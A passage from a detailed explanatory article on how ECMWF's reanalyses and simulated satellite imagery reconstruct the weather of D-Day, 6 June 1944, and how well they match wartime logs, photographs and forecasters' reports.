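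$$\frac{-0.5\times 2\times 2}{2^2+1^2}\times(996-1000)=+1.6\ \text{m/s}$$

The barometer reading raises the estimated speed of a distant wind by 1.6 metres per second, but it lowers the expected error only from 2 to about 1.8. Indirect evidence of this kind changes an estimate much more than it reduces the uncertainty.

The quality of the correction depends on whether the correlations in $B$ are realistic. Hersbach and colleagues describe a $B$ that combines a long-term average of how forecast errors behave with an estimate from an ensemble, which reflects the weather of the day. The ensemble's share rises from 15 per cent for the largest weather patterns to 74 per cent for the smallest. For 1979 to 1999, they used a long-term average with broader correlations than for later years, so that each of the fewer observations would influence a larger area. Observations were much sparser still in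 1944, so each one has to influence a wide area, which reduces local detail.

Humidity changes mainly through the movement of air in the model. Once the pressure readings have corrected the position of a depression, the winds around it carry moist and dry air to different places. Air that rises near a front cools, which raises its relative humidity, while sinking air warms and dries. Since $H$ includes a run of the model, 4D-Var accounts for some of these effects within the window, and they develop further in the next forecast.

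In this way, a reanalysis can produce a complete atmosphere from very little data. Welker and colleagues used the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, an American project that assimilates only surface pressure and takes sea temperatures and sea ice from monthly averages. It still provides wind, humidity and water vapour up to a height of several kilometres, and it shows the air over the Channel drying out on 6 June. Its assimilation method uses 56 parallel versions of the atmosphere instead of a cost function, but it relies on the same principle that errors in pressure are correlated with errors in the other variables.

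### ERA5 in June 1944

ERA5 reconstructs the weather of every year since 1940 with the forecasting system that ECMWF ran in 2016. Keeping the system fixed prevents improvements to the model from showing up as false changes in the climate. But the number of observations grew from about 17,000 a day in 1940 to 25 million a day in 2022, according to Hersbach's slides, *The ERA5 reanalysis* (2023).

ERA5's grid squares are 31 kilometres wide, so only four or five fit between the Isle of Wight and the landing beaches. ECMWF's specification gives 137 levels between the ground and a height of about 80 kilometres, and the model advances in 12-minute steps. About half a million squares cover the Earth's surface, which makes roughly 70 million boxes of air across all the levels, each with its own temperature, wind and humidity. In 1944, most of those values had no observation nearby.

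ERA5 stores its analyses every hour. If the August 2026 pictures came from ERA5, use UTC and are three hours apart, the first four (midnight to 9 am) belong to one assimilation window and the last two to the next, so different observations shaped the two groups. Part of the change between the 9 am and noon pictures could then come from the switch between windows. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, to which Hersbach contributed, attributes small jumps in surface wind at 10 and 22 UTC to this switch.

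Alongside the main reanalysis, ECMWF ran an ensemble of ten versions at about half the resolution, with a grid spacing of 63 kilometres. One version uses the observations unchanged. For the other nine, ECMWF added random errors to the observations, about as large as the errors it expects them to contain, and slightly altered the model's physics and the sea temperatures. A wide spread between the ten versions means the result depends more on the model than on the observations. ECMWF warns in its data documentation that the spread is only a relative guide and leaves out most systematic errors, which all ten versions may share.

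For the early 1940s, the atmospheric observations were mainly surface pressure and winds at sea. Hersbach gives the example of a 1941 storm that hit Portugal and Spain, which ERA5 reconstructed from those two types of reading. Sea temperatures and sea ice came from separate datasets.

It is less clear whether ERA5 used any upper-air observations for D-Day. Hersbach writes that none were available before "the mid-1940s", and June 1944 is almost exactly at that boundary. Some had certainly been digitised by 2014, when an ECMWF study used balloon winds and aircraft temperatures. That study used an early part of what seems to be the same experimental reanalysis as *The potential value of early (1939-1967) upper-air data in atmospheric climate reanalysis*. *The potential value* reports that adding the upper-air data removed much of the temperature bias that reanalyses based only on surface readings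 show in the Northern Hemisphere. Such a bias would matter for D-Day because temperature above the ground helps determine where cloud forms.

### Where the cloud comes from

The model generates the cloud in a reanalysis of 1944. Its equations create cloud where the air is moist, cool and rising enough, and remove it where the air dries out.

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2013) describes the cloud scheme in the version of the model used for the 2014 study. For every box of air, the model tracks the fraction that cloud covers and the amounts of liquid water, ice, rain and snow, and updates them at each time step. Condensation adds cloud, and so does moist air that spreads out from the tops of cumulus clouds. Evaporation removes cloud, and droplets and ice crystals that grow large enough fall out as rain or snow. Wind carries what is left into neighbouring boxes. The cloud in turn affects the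 weather by changing how much sunlight reaches the ground and how much heat escapes to space.

ERA5 has a later version of this scheme, described in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY41R2* (2016). Hersbach and colleagues list the improvements over the previous reanalysis, including better treatment of clouds that contain both water droplets and ice.

Jakob and Miller explain in *Parameterization of Physical Processes* (2003) that models need a cloud fraction because the processes that form clouds are much smaller than a grid box. Some parts of a 31-kilometre square are moister than others, so cloud can form in one corner before the average humidity reaches 100 per cent. The scheme has to estimate how much of the square is cloudy from average values for the whole square. As a result, an error of a few per cent in relative humidity can turn a clear sky into an overcast one, even though it hardly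 affects the position of a depression.

The clouds for 6 June were therefore worked out from the observations in several steps. Pressure readings helped ERA5 reconstruct the depression over the North Sea and the winds around it. The winds determined where drier air followed the cold front and where air rose or sank, and the cloud scheme calculated cloud from the resulting temperature and humidity. Errors could enter at each step. Satellite measurements from cloudy and rainy areas, which ERA5 uses for recent decades, would have provided a check on the final clouds, but there were none in 1944, so ERA5 had to rely on the model.

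The reconstruction almost certainly did not use the letter "c" in *Frobisher*'s log. This is an inference from the inputs ECMWF describes, none of which include cloud sightings. Its first reanalysis of the whole twentieth century assimilated surface pressure and winds at sea, the experimental one added upper-air data, and Hersbach's example from 1941 again used pressure and winds at sea. The ship's temperature readings probably had little effect, because ERA5's separate analysis of air temperature near the surface uses readings only from land. The useful parts of an entry like *Frobisher*'s were the wind and, where the log gave it, the pressure.

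Because the calculation did not use the sightings of cloud, they can serve as an independent test of it. If the model has thick cloud over a ship whose crew wrote "c", the agreement is evidence for the model's accuracy.

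## How does a computed atmosphere become a picture that looks like a satellite photo?

For each box of air, the weather model gives the fraction that cloud covers and the amounts of water and ice. Satellites instead detect radiation from the atmosphere and the ground, as ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026) explains, and scientists work out the weather from it. Making a satellite-style image requires the reverse, calculating the radiation, or at least something that resembles it, from the weather. The result depends on whether the imaginary satellite records reflected sunlight or heat.

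### Reflected sunlight

A visible-light image records the sunlight that cloud, land and sea reflect into space. According to Penn State's *Infrared Satellite Imagery*, it is like what human eyes would see from orbit and is not very useful at night. The brightness of each point is its reflectance, which *Simulation of top-of-the-atmosphere visible reflectances with the IFS*, by Lupu, Schröttle and Lopez, defines as the percentage of incoming sunlight that goes back out. When the sun is high, open sea reflects roughly 5 per cent and looks very dark.

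A cloud's reflectance depends mainly on its optical depth, $\tau$, defined so that a fraction $e^{-\tau}$ of the light passes through without hitting a droplet. At an optical depth of 2, this is only 14 per cent, but most of the rest also reaches the ground because droplets scatter light mostly forwards.

A common way to estimate the reflectance is the two-stream approximation, which treats all light as travelling either up or down. Colorado State University's *Approximations* (2004) recommends it mainly for the insight it offers. For a cloud that absorbs no light, above a black surface, one textbook version is

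$$R=\frac{(1-g)\tau}{2+(1-g)\tau}$$

Here $g$ describes how strongly the droplets scatter light forwards. It would be 1 if all the light carried straight on and 0 if equal amounts went forwards and backwards. For cloud droplets it is about 0.85. At an optical depth of 10,

$$R=\frac{0.15\times 10}{2+0.15\times 10}=\frac{1.5}{3.5}\approx 0.43$$

The same calculation gives a reflectance of 13 per cent at an optical depth of 2 and 75 per cent at 40. In a photograph, the ground would show through the thinnest of these clouds, and the thickest would be bright white. These figures are rough. Harshvardhan and King (1993) found that simple two-stream formulas get a cloud's reflectance wrong by much more than 5 per cent under most conditions.

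To use the formula, someone has to turn the model's cloud water into an optical depth:

$$\tau=\frac{3W}{2\rho r}$$

$W$ is the mass of cloud water above each square metre, $\rho$ is the density of water and $r$ is the effective radius of the droplets. If $r$ is 10 micrometres, only 67 grams of water per square metre gives an optical depth of 10. If $r$ is half that, the same mass of water has an optical depth of 20 and reflects 60 per cent of the light instead of 43. Colorado State University notes that most models predict the mass of water but not the particle size, which modellers have to specify. The brightness of a computed cloud therefore depends partly on the size they assume.

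### Emitted heat

An infrared image records heat, so it works equally well by day and by night. Warmer surfaces emit more heat, and an ideal emitter gives off a total of $\sigma T^4$, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is the constant $5.67\times10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per K⁴. Weather satellites measure only a narrow band of wavelengths, often near 10.8 micrometres, where clear air lets most of the heat through. The last column gives the comparison for that wavelength.

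| | Temperature | Heat emitted (W/m²) | Compared with the sea, all wavelengths | Compared with the sea, 10.8 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cloud top | 220 K (−53 °C) | 133 | 36% | 25% |
| Low cloud | 278 K (5 °C) | 339 | 91% | 89% |
| Sea | 285 K (12 °C) | 374 | 100% | 100% |

Infrared images usually show cold surfaces as white and warm ones as black. On a scale that follows temperature, with the sea black and the high cloud white, the low cloud is only 7/65, or 11 per cent, of the way from black to white, so it nearly disappears. In visible light the same cloud, with an optical depth of 10, would be about eight times as bright as the sea.

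Muller's *Identifying Fog Using VIS and IR GOES Imagery* shows this with two real images of New Mexico taken at the same moment. The fog in the valleys is bright in the visible image but hard to distinguish from the ground in the infrared one. By contrast, thin, high cirrus can be almost transparent in visible light but stands out in infrared because it is so cold, according to *A new view of Earth's land surface and clouds with the IFS* by Schröttle, Lupu and colleagues.

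This drawback of infrared is serious for D-Day because the planners' limit on cloud applied below 8,000 feet. An infrared-style picture would show the high cloud along the fronts prominently but miss much of the low cloud that could hide a target from a bomber.

### Colouring a map or computing the light

The quick way to imitate a satellite photo is to take a map of cloud cover and lay white over a coloured background, making the white more opaque where the cover is greater. With a cover of $c$, between 0 and 1, the colour of each point is

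$$c\times\text{white}+(1-c)\times\text{background}$$

Anyone can do this with ERA5's cloud data, but cloud cover doesn't measure thickness. A sheet of cirrus with an optical depth of 0.5 reflects less than 4 per cent of sunlight by the formula above, yet this method shows it as solid white if it fills the grid box.

The more thorough way is to compute the radiation itself. ECMWF uses RTTOV, a fast program that computes how radiation passes through the atmosphere. NWP SAF's *Simulating satellite imagery to verify NWP models for forecasting* describes how RTTOV takes the state of a model atmosphere and calculates what a particular satellite instrument would measure at the top of that atmosphere. Forecasters can then compare the model's cloud with a real satellite image.

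ECMWF has made infrared images in this way since 2005. Visible light is harder because it bounces between droplets many times before it escapes, and Necker writes that the computing cost was prohibitive for forecasting until recently. An addition to RTTOV called MFASIS solved this by doing most of the work in advance. Lupu, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of top-of-the-atmosphere visible reflectances*, and an earlier ECMWF technical report describe the steps:

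1. For each column of the model, the program reads the temperature, humidity, cloud fraction, liquid water, ice and snow at every level, along with surface conditions such as wind and snow depth.
2. It simplifies the cloud to one layer of water cloud with one layer of ice cloud above it, and uses assumed particle sizes to calculate an optical depth for each.
3. It sets the brightness of the surface underneath. For land without snow, this comes from a monthly atlas based on satellite data from 2007.
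4. It looks up the reflectance in a large precomputed table with eight inputs, including the angles of the sun and the satellite, the brightness of the surface and the two optical depths. A newer version replaces the table with a neural network.
5. For a colour picture, it repeats the calculation at blue, green and red wavelengths and combines the results.

ECMWF's standard product places both the sun and the satellite directly overhead at every point on Earth. No real satellite could have this view, but it gives the whole globe permanent daylight, so forecasters can see low cloud at night.

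Comparisons with real images suggest that the method works well for large weather systems. Schröttle and colleagues compared a 36-hour forecast with a Meteosat image from noon UTC on 27 September 2023, when two cyclones were affecting the British Isles. The fronts and cyclone centres matched well, but individual storms over the Mediterranean appeared in the wrong places. The forecast started from modern satellite data, so the comparison tests the drawing method but provides little evidence about the accuracy of a 1944 reconstruction.

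ECMWF also compared simulated images with those from four satellites over two months in 2021, and they agreed fairly well overall. The largest errors in the model's cloud were in the tropics, where clusters of low cloud over the ocean were much too large. The program handles each column separately, so it leaves out the shadows that clouds cast on one another, and its errors grow when the sun is low. Lupu and colleagues add that some low clouds look too dim, which could affect the images of the Channel.

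### Which method did the D-Day team use?

The team has not published its method for drawing the images, and neither Gizmodo nor Popular Science describes it, so the explanation that follows is inference.

The sun rose over the landing beaches shortly before 4 am UTC, or 6 am by the troops' watches, so the midnight picture cannot be an ordinary visible-light view. If the six pictures are evenly spaced, neither can the 3 am one. The night pictures must therefore use infrared, artificial daylight or a drawing of the cloud cover.

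Plain infrared is unlikely, because it gives one number for each point and cannot produce a blue sea. The team could have laid infrared cloud over a coloured map. Some real satellite products do this at night, according to the RGB Satellite Community, with semi-transparent cloud over a layer of city lights. (The lights would be wrong for June 1944, when the blackout was in force.)

ECMWF's simulated visible-light images would explain the pictures better. ECMWF forecasters helped to make the pictures, and recent versions of its model produce visible images as a standard output, normally every three hours. If Hawkins's "new reanalysis" came from a recent version, the team would have had suitable images with almost no extra work. The pictures' three-hour spacing fits this explanation, but the interval is so common in meteorology that it is weak evidence. If the team used the existing ERA5 data,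 it would have had to run RTTOV separately, because ERA5's model dates from 2016 and ECMWF added the visible-light calculation in 2023.

On the other hand, Hawkins's phrase "a bit like a satellite image" would be a more natural description of white cloud painted on a map than of a full radiation calculation, which it would understate.

Thin cirrus offers a partial check on how the picture was made. Someone could use ERA5 to find a place where the only cloud at a given hour was a thin, high layer that filled the grid box, then look at the same place in the picture. Solid white there would suggest that the picture maps cloud cover, while faint white would suggest that it simulates sunlight. The check would fail if the new reanalysis put the cirrus somewhere else.

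### What the style hides

Real satellite images contain much finer detail than a reanalysis. The Meteosat imager in ECMWF's 2021 comparison has pixels 3 kilometres wide directly below the satellite, and the other three imagers have pixels of half a kilometre. One 31-kilometre ERA5 square covers the area of more than 100 of those Meteosat pixels. Small fair-weather clouds are often about a kilometre across, so one square could contain hundreds of them, but the reanalysis gives only one value for their total cover.

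ECMWF tried to reduce this problem in its 2014 study by running forecasts on a 16-kilometre grid for the days around D-Day, to make the wind and cloud more realistic. Even that grid is far too coarse to show single clouds. If the 2026 pictures have wispy edges or texture finer than the grid, that detail came from smoothing or decoration.

Partial cover causes a related problem. Suppose that cloud with an optical depth of 10 covers half of a square over the sea. The average reflectance is about

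$$0.5\times 43\%+0.5\times 5\%=24\%$$

The picture would show nearly the same grey for a continuous sheet of thin cloud with an optical depth of about 4, but only the broken cloud would have given a pilot underneath large gaps to see through.

Cloud at several heights adds another ambiguity. If low and high cloud each cover half of a square, the total cover could be 50 per cent, if one is directly above the other, or 100 per cent, if they are side by side. If their positions are unrelated, it is 75 per cent. The model does not record where in the square each cloud is, so the software has to assume an overlap. Necker lists the choice of overlap among the unsolved difficulties of simulating visible light.

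A view from above also shows the tops of clouds but not the height of their bases, which bomber crews and naval gunners needed to know. A thick layer with its base at 500 feet can look as white as one with its base at 5,000. ECMWF has a false-colour style that would help a little by showing low cloud in yellow and thin, high cloud in blue, but it looks much less like a photograph.

The pictures also don't show uncertainty. ERA5 has ten alternative versions of the weather for every date, and these can differ on whether there is a gap in the cloud. If five had a gap over Normandy and five did not, a picture of any one version would look equally definite. Averaging all ten would make the area pale grey, which most people would take for thin cloud. A map of how many versions have cloud at each point would show the uncertainty properly.

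## What do the pictures show, and does it match what people saw?

The University of Reading described its six panels only in general terms, not one by one, so comparing them with the records of 1944 first requires working out the time each panel shows. If the panels are evenly spaced and use UTC, they show the sky at 2, 5, 8 and 11 am and at 2 and 5 pm by the troops' watches. If the university meant Double British Summer Time, every panel is two hours earlier, and the first shows the sky at 10 pm UTC on 5 June.

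The best guide to the order in which the cloud came and went is a set of maps that ECMWF made in 2014 from its 16-kilometre forecasts. ECMWF printed them next to photographs and extracts from a report that Stagg sent Eisenhower about two weeks after the landings. The maps cannot confirm the 2026 pictures, because both come from weather models and probably share many of the same observations. Confirmation can come only from people who looked at the sky that day.

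### Midnight to sunrise

If the panel times are in UTC, the airborne troops arrived before the first panel. According to the Navy Department Library's *The NEPTUNE Assaults*, a US Navy history of the landings, the German naval commander in the west heard of paratroops near the river Orne at 1.30 am. German clocks were two hours ahead of UTC in June 1944, so this was 23:30 UTC on 5 June.

The first aircrews to go in found more cloud than they expected. According to the Royal Meteorological Society, the planes that were to mark the drop zones ran into banks of cloud over the French coast, and the transports behind them hit the same cloud and had to break formation. A midnight panel showing the Norman coast entirely clear would therefore be hard to believe.

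At 02:00 UTC (4:00 am for the troops), the cruisers HMS *Frobisher* and HMS *Hawkins* recorded a cloudy sky. Neither ship logged the cloud's height or thickness. At 03:15 UTC (5:15 am), Bates came up from the Admiralty's bunker in London and saw bombers heading for Normandy in a "clearing sky". He wrote this more than sixty years later, but it fits the university's description of southern England as only partly hidden by cloud.

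### The landings

Stagg's report for 0545 reads "Beachhead clear, with low cloud inland". ECMWF does not state which time zone he used. A report to Eisenhower would most naturally use the forces' own time, in which case 0545 was 03:45 UTC, just before sunrise and about 45 minutes before the first landings. If Stagg was using UTC, he was describing the sky at 07:45 by the troops' watches, more than an hour after the first men landed.

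Eisenhower's report, which the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces, supports the earlier time. He wrote of "large areas of temporarily clear sky" in the hour before the seaborne landings, roughly 03:30 to 04:30 UTC for the American beaches. He also wrote that the cloud was well broken and its base generally above 4,000 feet, twice the height in Stagg's last forecast. But Eisenhower may have taken all this from Stagg, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

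ECMWF's map for the early morning shows the cloud starting to clear over the Channel, with partial cloud over the beaches. This is cloudier than Stagg's "clear" but close to Eisenhower's "well broken".

The photographs are less encouraging. Two pictures of landing craft approaching Omaha beach are dark. On its earlier D-Day page, ECMWF called them two of many that "reveal overcast conditions", in a passage that De Savage (2011) copied into an online forum. In 2014 ECMWF wrote more cautiously that they give "a dark view" of the approach. That caution seems right, since a low sun, smoke from the bombardment or the film's exposure could darken a photograph. But if there were many such pictures, at least part of the coast was probably under thick cloud.

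The Navy Department Library describes the sky off the beaches during the assaults as "fair to cloudy with cloud increasing", but the university says the sky was clearing.

These accounts conflict, but they could all be true if they describe different places or times. The five beaches were spread over some 50 miles of coast, and the clear areas Eisenhower mentioned were only temporary. Broken cloud behind a cold front can close up and open again within an hour or so, and panels three hours apart would not show most of those changes.

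### Late morning and afternoon

A photograph from Nan White, a sector of Juno beach, shows Canadian troops coming ashore with bicycles shortly before midday, under a sky that is still cloudy. The time is probably by the troops' clocks, which would make it a little before 10 UTC. ECMWF's maps show the Channel continuing to clear during these hours, which agrees with what Stagg reported for the late morning.

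The evidence for the afternoon is much better. Many photographs show sunshine, including some of British soldiers talking to local people, and ECMWF's earlier page mentions clear skies over Omaha.

The first regular weather report from Normandy also dates from the afternoon. According to ECMWF's 2014 study, the first such report to reach the Met Office came from Sword Beach, the easternmost of the five landing beaches, at 13 UTC, or 3 pm by the troops' clocks. It described mainly sunny weather with a north-westerly wind at Force 4. The university, citing the Copernicus Climate Change Service, places the first report "on the morning of 6 June", and Popular Science repeats this.

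The 2014 version is almost certainly correct, because it names the beach and the hour. 13 UTC was the standard time for weather charts in 1944, and the Met Office's *Weather Observation Chart at 1300 GMT on 6 June 1944* survives. The mistake probably arose when one organisation reused another's text. Meteoroloji Genel Müdürlüğü's Turkish version of the Copernicus article gives the same sunshine and Force 4 north-westerly wind, but as the forecast for the morning, and it mentions neither Sword Beach nor 13 UTC. The article refers readers to the 2014 study for more detail, so that study is the likely source.

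After the correction, the university's one piece of evidence from 1944 can test only the end of the sequence, not the morning. If the panels use the troops' clocks, the report matches the time of the 3 pm panel, and if they use UTC, it falls between the last two panels.

It also removes a contradiction from the university's account. The announcement opens with "thick cloud" over France and the Channel on the morning of D-Day, then cites as a match a report of mainly sunny weather on the beaches that same morning. Thick cloud in the morning and sunshine by mid-afternoon would make much more sense.

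### Was the Channel clear?

The university and Gizmodo were describing different pictures. The university described a cloudy Channel in the main image, while Gizmodo's caption described a clear one in the six panels, which cover fifteen hours.

The records from 1944 suggest that both descriptions could be right at different times. In the early morning the cloud over the Channel was only starting to clear, so the university's description fits the first half of the sequence. By the afternoon the Channel may have been clear enough to fit Gizmodo's. But the caption applies its description to the whole period "from midnight to 3pm". The cloud recorded in the two cruisers' logs and the aircrews' experience over the coast both contradict that. Gizmodo's article also contradicts the caption, since it describes cloud stretching into the Channel towards France.

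Popular Science described a grey day over Britain and most of the Channel, with small clearer patches on either side. The wording follows the university's announcement so closely that it probably doesn't count as independent support for the university's reading of the pictures.

### The wind and the waves

Forecasters can estimate winds from real satellite images by tracking clouds from one frame to the next, but this gives the wind at the height of the cloud, not at the surface. The D-Day panels are also three hours apart, which is too long to track most small clouds.

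During the crossing, according to the Navy Department Library, the wind was west-south-westerly at Force 5 and veered (turned clockwise) to west-north-westerly. It eased at times but had strong gusts. *Battle Summary 39*, a naval staff history, records that wind and tidal streams together forced some craft to steer as much as 40 degrees off their intended track. For a convoy moving at 5 knots, as many of the landing craft did, that means correcting for a sideways push of about

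$$5\times\sin 40^\circ\approx 3.2\ \text{knots}$$

The wind off the beaches was still fresh. ECMWF's maps show it strengthening in the early morning and shifting from roughly parallel to the coast to slightly onshore, while over much of the Channel it became north-westerly. The Navy Department Library gives west-north-west at Force 4 during the assaults, and the drift of smoke at Omaha suggested a wind from the west or west-north-west. Bates's figures for the ships off Omaha give a gusty north-westerly of 12 to 18 knots (Force 4 to 5) at both 01 UTC (3 am) and 16 UTC (6 pm). Gusts reached about 40 kilometres an hour (22 knots), according to Meteoroloji Genel Müdürlüğü.

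The sources disagree about when the wind reached the north-west, but they nearly agree on its final direction. West-north-west and north-west are only 22.5 degrees apart, and the forecasters in Bates's section accepted errors of that size. Stagg later linked the north-westerly wind to the depression over the North Sea, which had unexpectedly moved south.

The wind direction mattered because the Cotentin Peninsula, which sticks out into the Channel west of the beaches, shelters them from a westerly wind. A north-westerly crosses more open water and builds larger waves. Bates compiled the wave heights below from a memorandum of 30 June 1944 and a later history of the amphibious tanks. The early morning figures are for the places where the tanks entered the water.

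| Troops' clocks | UTC | Place | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am | 01:00 | Omaha, 10 nautical miles out | 3–4 ft, occasionally 6 ft |
| 5.40–6.40 am | 03:40–04:40 | Omaha, 3.5 miles out | 3–4 ft |
| 5.40–6.40 am | 03:40–04:40 | Gold and Juno, 0.4 miles out | 3 ft |
| 5.40–6.40 am | 03:40–04:40 | Utah, 0.6 miles out | 2 ft |
| 5.40–6.40 am | 03:40–04:40 | Sword, 2.2 miles out | Under 2 ft |
| Noon | 10:00 | Omaha, unloading area | 3–4 ft |
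| 6 pm | 16:00 | Omaha, offshore | 2–3 ft |

Utah, on the eastern side of the Cotentin peninsula, was calmer than Gold and Juno at a similar distance from the shore, as expected given the peninsula's shelter. That shelter doesn't explain why Sword had the lowest waves, although it was the farthest from the peninsula. The surf was lower than the waves offshore, at about 2 feet on Omaha and less on Utah at noon.

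The Navy Department Library gives waves of 5 to 6 feet in mid-Channel during the crossing. ECMWF calculated the waves separately by running its reconstructed winds through an ocean-wave model with an 11-kilometre grid. The model calculates significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. The largest waves are usually about twice as high. On 6 June the largest waves in mid-Channel stayed above 2 metres (6.6 feet), so the significant height was above 1 metre (3.3 feet). The navy's figure falls between these two heights.

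In ECMWF's reconstruction, the largest waves off the beaches rose above 1 metre during the morning. Bates lists higher waves, of 6 feet, for the ships off Omaha, but those ships were ten nautical miles out, so a value between those for the coast and mid-Channel is about right. The comparison can't be exact because most wartime observers judged waves by eye, and the navy doesn't explain whether its figures are averages or closer to the maximum.

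The match for wind is better than the one for cloud because it involves numbers. It is not wholly independent, though, because ECMWF's reanalysis used wind readings from the ships. The Sword Beach report may be a more independent test of the wind, since the Normandy observations ECMWF used were all nominally from ships.

### How much does the match prove?

The pictures match the witnesses' accounts on the main point. There was a good deal of cloud, broken in places, over Britain and the Channel early on 6 June, and by the afternoon the beaches were mostly sunny. The weather was certainly better than on 5 June, when Eisenhower called it "impossible" in a cable reproduced by DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. The match is weaker for the hours around the landings, when Stagg wrote "clear", the photographs look overcast and the navy reported increasing cloud.

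Those are the hours people care about most, and the general match does little to settle them. Broken cloud is normal behind a cold front, so even a poor reconstruction would probably have some. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accurate picture is certain to show broken cloud around Normandy and an inaccurate one shows it 80 per cent of the time. Finding broken cloud should then raise the odds that the picture is accurate by a factor of only

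$$\frac{1}{0.8}=1.25$$

Someone who began with even odds that the picture was accurate would end up 56 per cent confident. A precise observation would raise confidence far more. If a witness had timed the edge of the cloud as it crossed a beach, and an inaccurate picture had a one in five chance of matching that time, a match would raise the same person's confidence from 50 to 83 per cent.

The records of 1944 contain little of that kind, and uncertainty about clocks weakens what there is. Cloud moving at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, more than the width of an ERA5 grid square. Stagg's 0545 is uncertain by two hours, in which the cloud would move 74 kilometres. In the three hours between panels, it would move 111 kilometres, most of the way from the Isle of Wight to Normandy. A gap over Omaha at 0545 could therefore be well inland by the next picture. A picture could also put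 the gap in the wrong place and still appear correct to someone unsure of the hour.

Stagg's report is itself an imperfect standard of comparison. It summarised the weather of the Channel and the beachhead in a few words for each part of the day. For 8 June it described stronger winds than *Frobisher* and *Hawkins* logged off the Normandy coast, where *Frobisher* had only "light airs" at 18 UTC (8 pm). When ECMWF used the same method for the storm of 19 to 22 June, the model's cloud over the Channel had "only limited agreement" with Stagg's summaries. Either the model or Stagg must often have been wrong about the cloud in that storm, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on their agreement about D-Day.

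The deck logs would allow a stricter test. After the "c" at 02 UTC, *Frobisher*'s log should have letters for the sky at 06, 10 and 14 UTC, and many other ships were off the same coast. If the panels are in UTC, the 6 am panel is for the same time as a log reading. Anyone with the underlying data could compare the reconstructed cloud over each ship at that hour with what its crew recorded, and count how often the two agree.

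## How reliable is the reconstruction, and what would improve it?

ECMWF's first reconstruction of D-Day, in 2004, put the main storm in the wrong place. By the morning of 6 June 1944 the depression was over the North Sea, but in the reconstruction it still stretched from the west of Scotland to between Iceland and Norway. The reconstructed cold front stalled in the western Channel and faded out, although the real front cleared the Channel on the morning of 5 June.

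The weather over Normandy on 6 June nevertheless came out fairly realistic, except that the wind was too westerly. ECMWF later called the result a reasonable first attempt. Judging the 2026 pictures by the beaches alone could therefore mislead, because a reconstruction can get the weather there roughly right while putting the front that caused it in the wrong place.

### What changed after 2004

The 2004 study reused the system from ERA-40, a reanalysis that begins in 1957, when there were far more observations. ECMWF did not adjust the system for the fewer and poorer readings of 1944. It took its observations from a single source, and it used sea temperatures from a later year because it had no usable analysis of them for June 1944.

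For the 2014 study, ECMWF had five collections of observations and an analysis of sea temperatures for June 1944. It first ran ten versions of the reanalysis with altered surface readings and sea temperatures. It used the differences between them to estimate how uncertain the background forecast was and decide how much weight to give the observations. Each assimilation window lasted 24 hours, twice as long as in ERA5.

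ECMWF blended in the observations on a grid of about 125 kilometres in both studies, so better data and a better method, rather than a finer grid, explain why the 2014 reconstruction shows the front crossing the Channel.

The 2014 version agreed well with the charts in Stagg's memoir on the positions of the main depressions. But on the morning of 6 June, its pressure in the North Sea depression was several hPa higher than on the British and German charts of the time. It also showed the Channel clearing a little later on 5 June than Stagg's account implies.

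Stagg's charts are also an imperfect standard. He could not find the ones he had used in June 1944, so he printed copies of charts drawn a week or two later, which the forecasters had accepted as similar enough to their own. He admitted that the originals must sometimes have looked very different.

Forecasts provide another test, because a forecast that starts from an accurate analysis should match what happened next. ECMWF's forecast from 00 UTC on 3 June captured the main weather pattern at noon on 6 June, three and a half days later, although it made the North Sea depression too deep. A forecast of the same length from 00 UTC on 2 June did much worse, with only a weak depression north of Scotland at noon on 5 June. ECMWF does not claim that its analysis of 2 June is especially good. The reconstruction seems to be better for the days just before the landings than for the start of the month.

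The Twentieth Century Reanalysis gives similar results from surface pressure alone. Welker and colleagues found that its 56 parallel versions differed little in their pressure maps for early June and none had a fundamentally different pattern. However, this reanalysis and ECMWF's 2014 study used readings from the same databank of surface pressure, so an error there could affect both. Welker and colleagues also mention a dispute about how well the Twentieth Century Reanalysis represents storms before 1950. One group found that it disagreed considerably with observations over the north-east Atlantic, while another found good agreement back to about 1893.

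*The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022* reports that ERA5's arrangement of highs, lows and fronts over the Northern Hemisphere is generally reliable from the early 1940s. Over the Southern Hemisphere, the reconstruction of the early years is mainly statistical, so it shows plausible weather but not necessarily the actual weather on a given day.

The 2026 pictures therefore probably show the storm in about the right place. Whether they show the cloud more accurately than earlier attempts depends largely on whether the team had more or better observations, and neither Hawkins nor the university has disclosed this.

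### Gaps over France and above the ground

ECMWF's databases in 2014 had no surface readings from occupied France. The nearest were from Jersey, where observers reported only by day, and from the invasion fleet. The ships sent fewer reports around the time of the first landings, when their crews were busy.

This gap matters less for the beaches than for the cloud inland. The air that reached the beaches on the morning of 6 June came from the west and north-west, where British stations and ships had measured it. Inland, there were no surface readings to correct the model's cloud, including the breaks that the university pointed out over northern France.

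ECMWF also had very few readings from above the ground in western Europe for the 24 hours from 09 UTC on 4 June. The forecasters of 1944 had many more. Robert Bundgaard, who worked on the American team, wrote forty years later that "the coverage was not as bad as thought". Reconnaissance aircraft measured the air as they climbed and descended, and balloons provided more soundings. The British and German daily weather reports contain some of these readings. Archivists had scanned the pages by 2014, but nobody had yet converted the numbers into digital data.

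Even without these readings, the 2014 reconstruction's maps of the atmosphere at about 5.5 kilometres agreed well with the Met Office's wartime charts, so the large-scale winds at that height were probably about right. Moisture is less certain, because the same wind pattern can carry damp or dry air, and the missing soundings could have shown which it was.

Recovered records cannot fill every gap. There were few observations over the central North Atlantic in 1944, and ECMWF expects coverage there to stay sparse.

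### Thirteen vessels in one harbour

At 10 UTC on 6 June, the crews of twelve Royal Navy ships and a submarine recorded the weather at Scapa Flow, the naval anchorage in the Orkney Islands, north of the Scottish mainland. The database gives all thirteen the same position, so their pressure readings should nearly agree, but they differ by up to 24 hPa, about the difference between an ordinary day and one with a fairly deep depression overhead.

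Part of the range came from a unit conversion error. The log of HMS *Striker* gives 29.22 inches of mercury, or 989.5 hPa, but the database has 985.3 hPa. Correcting the error reduces the range to just under 20 hPa. ECMWF's automatic bias correction narrowed it further, but only to 17.5 hPa.

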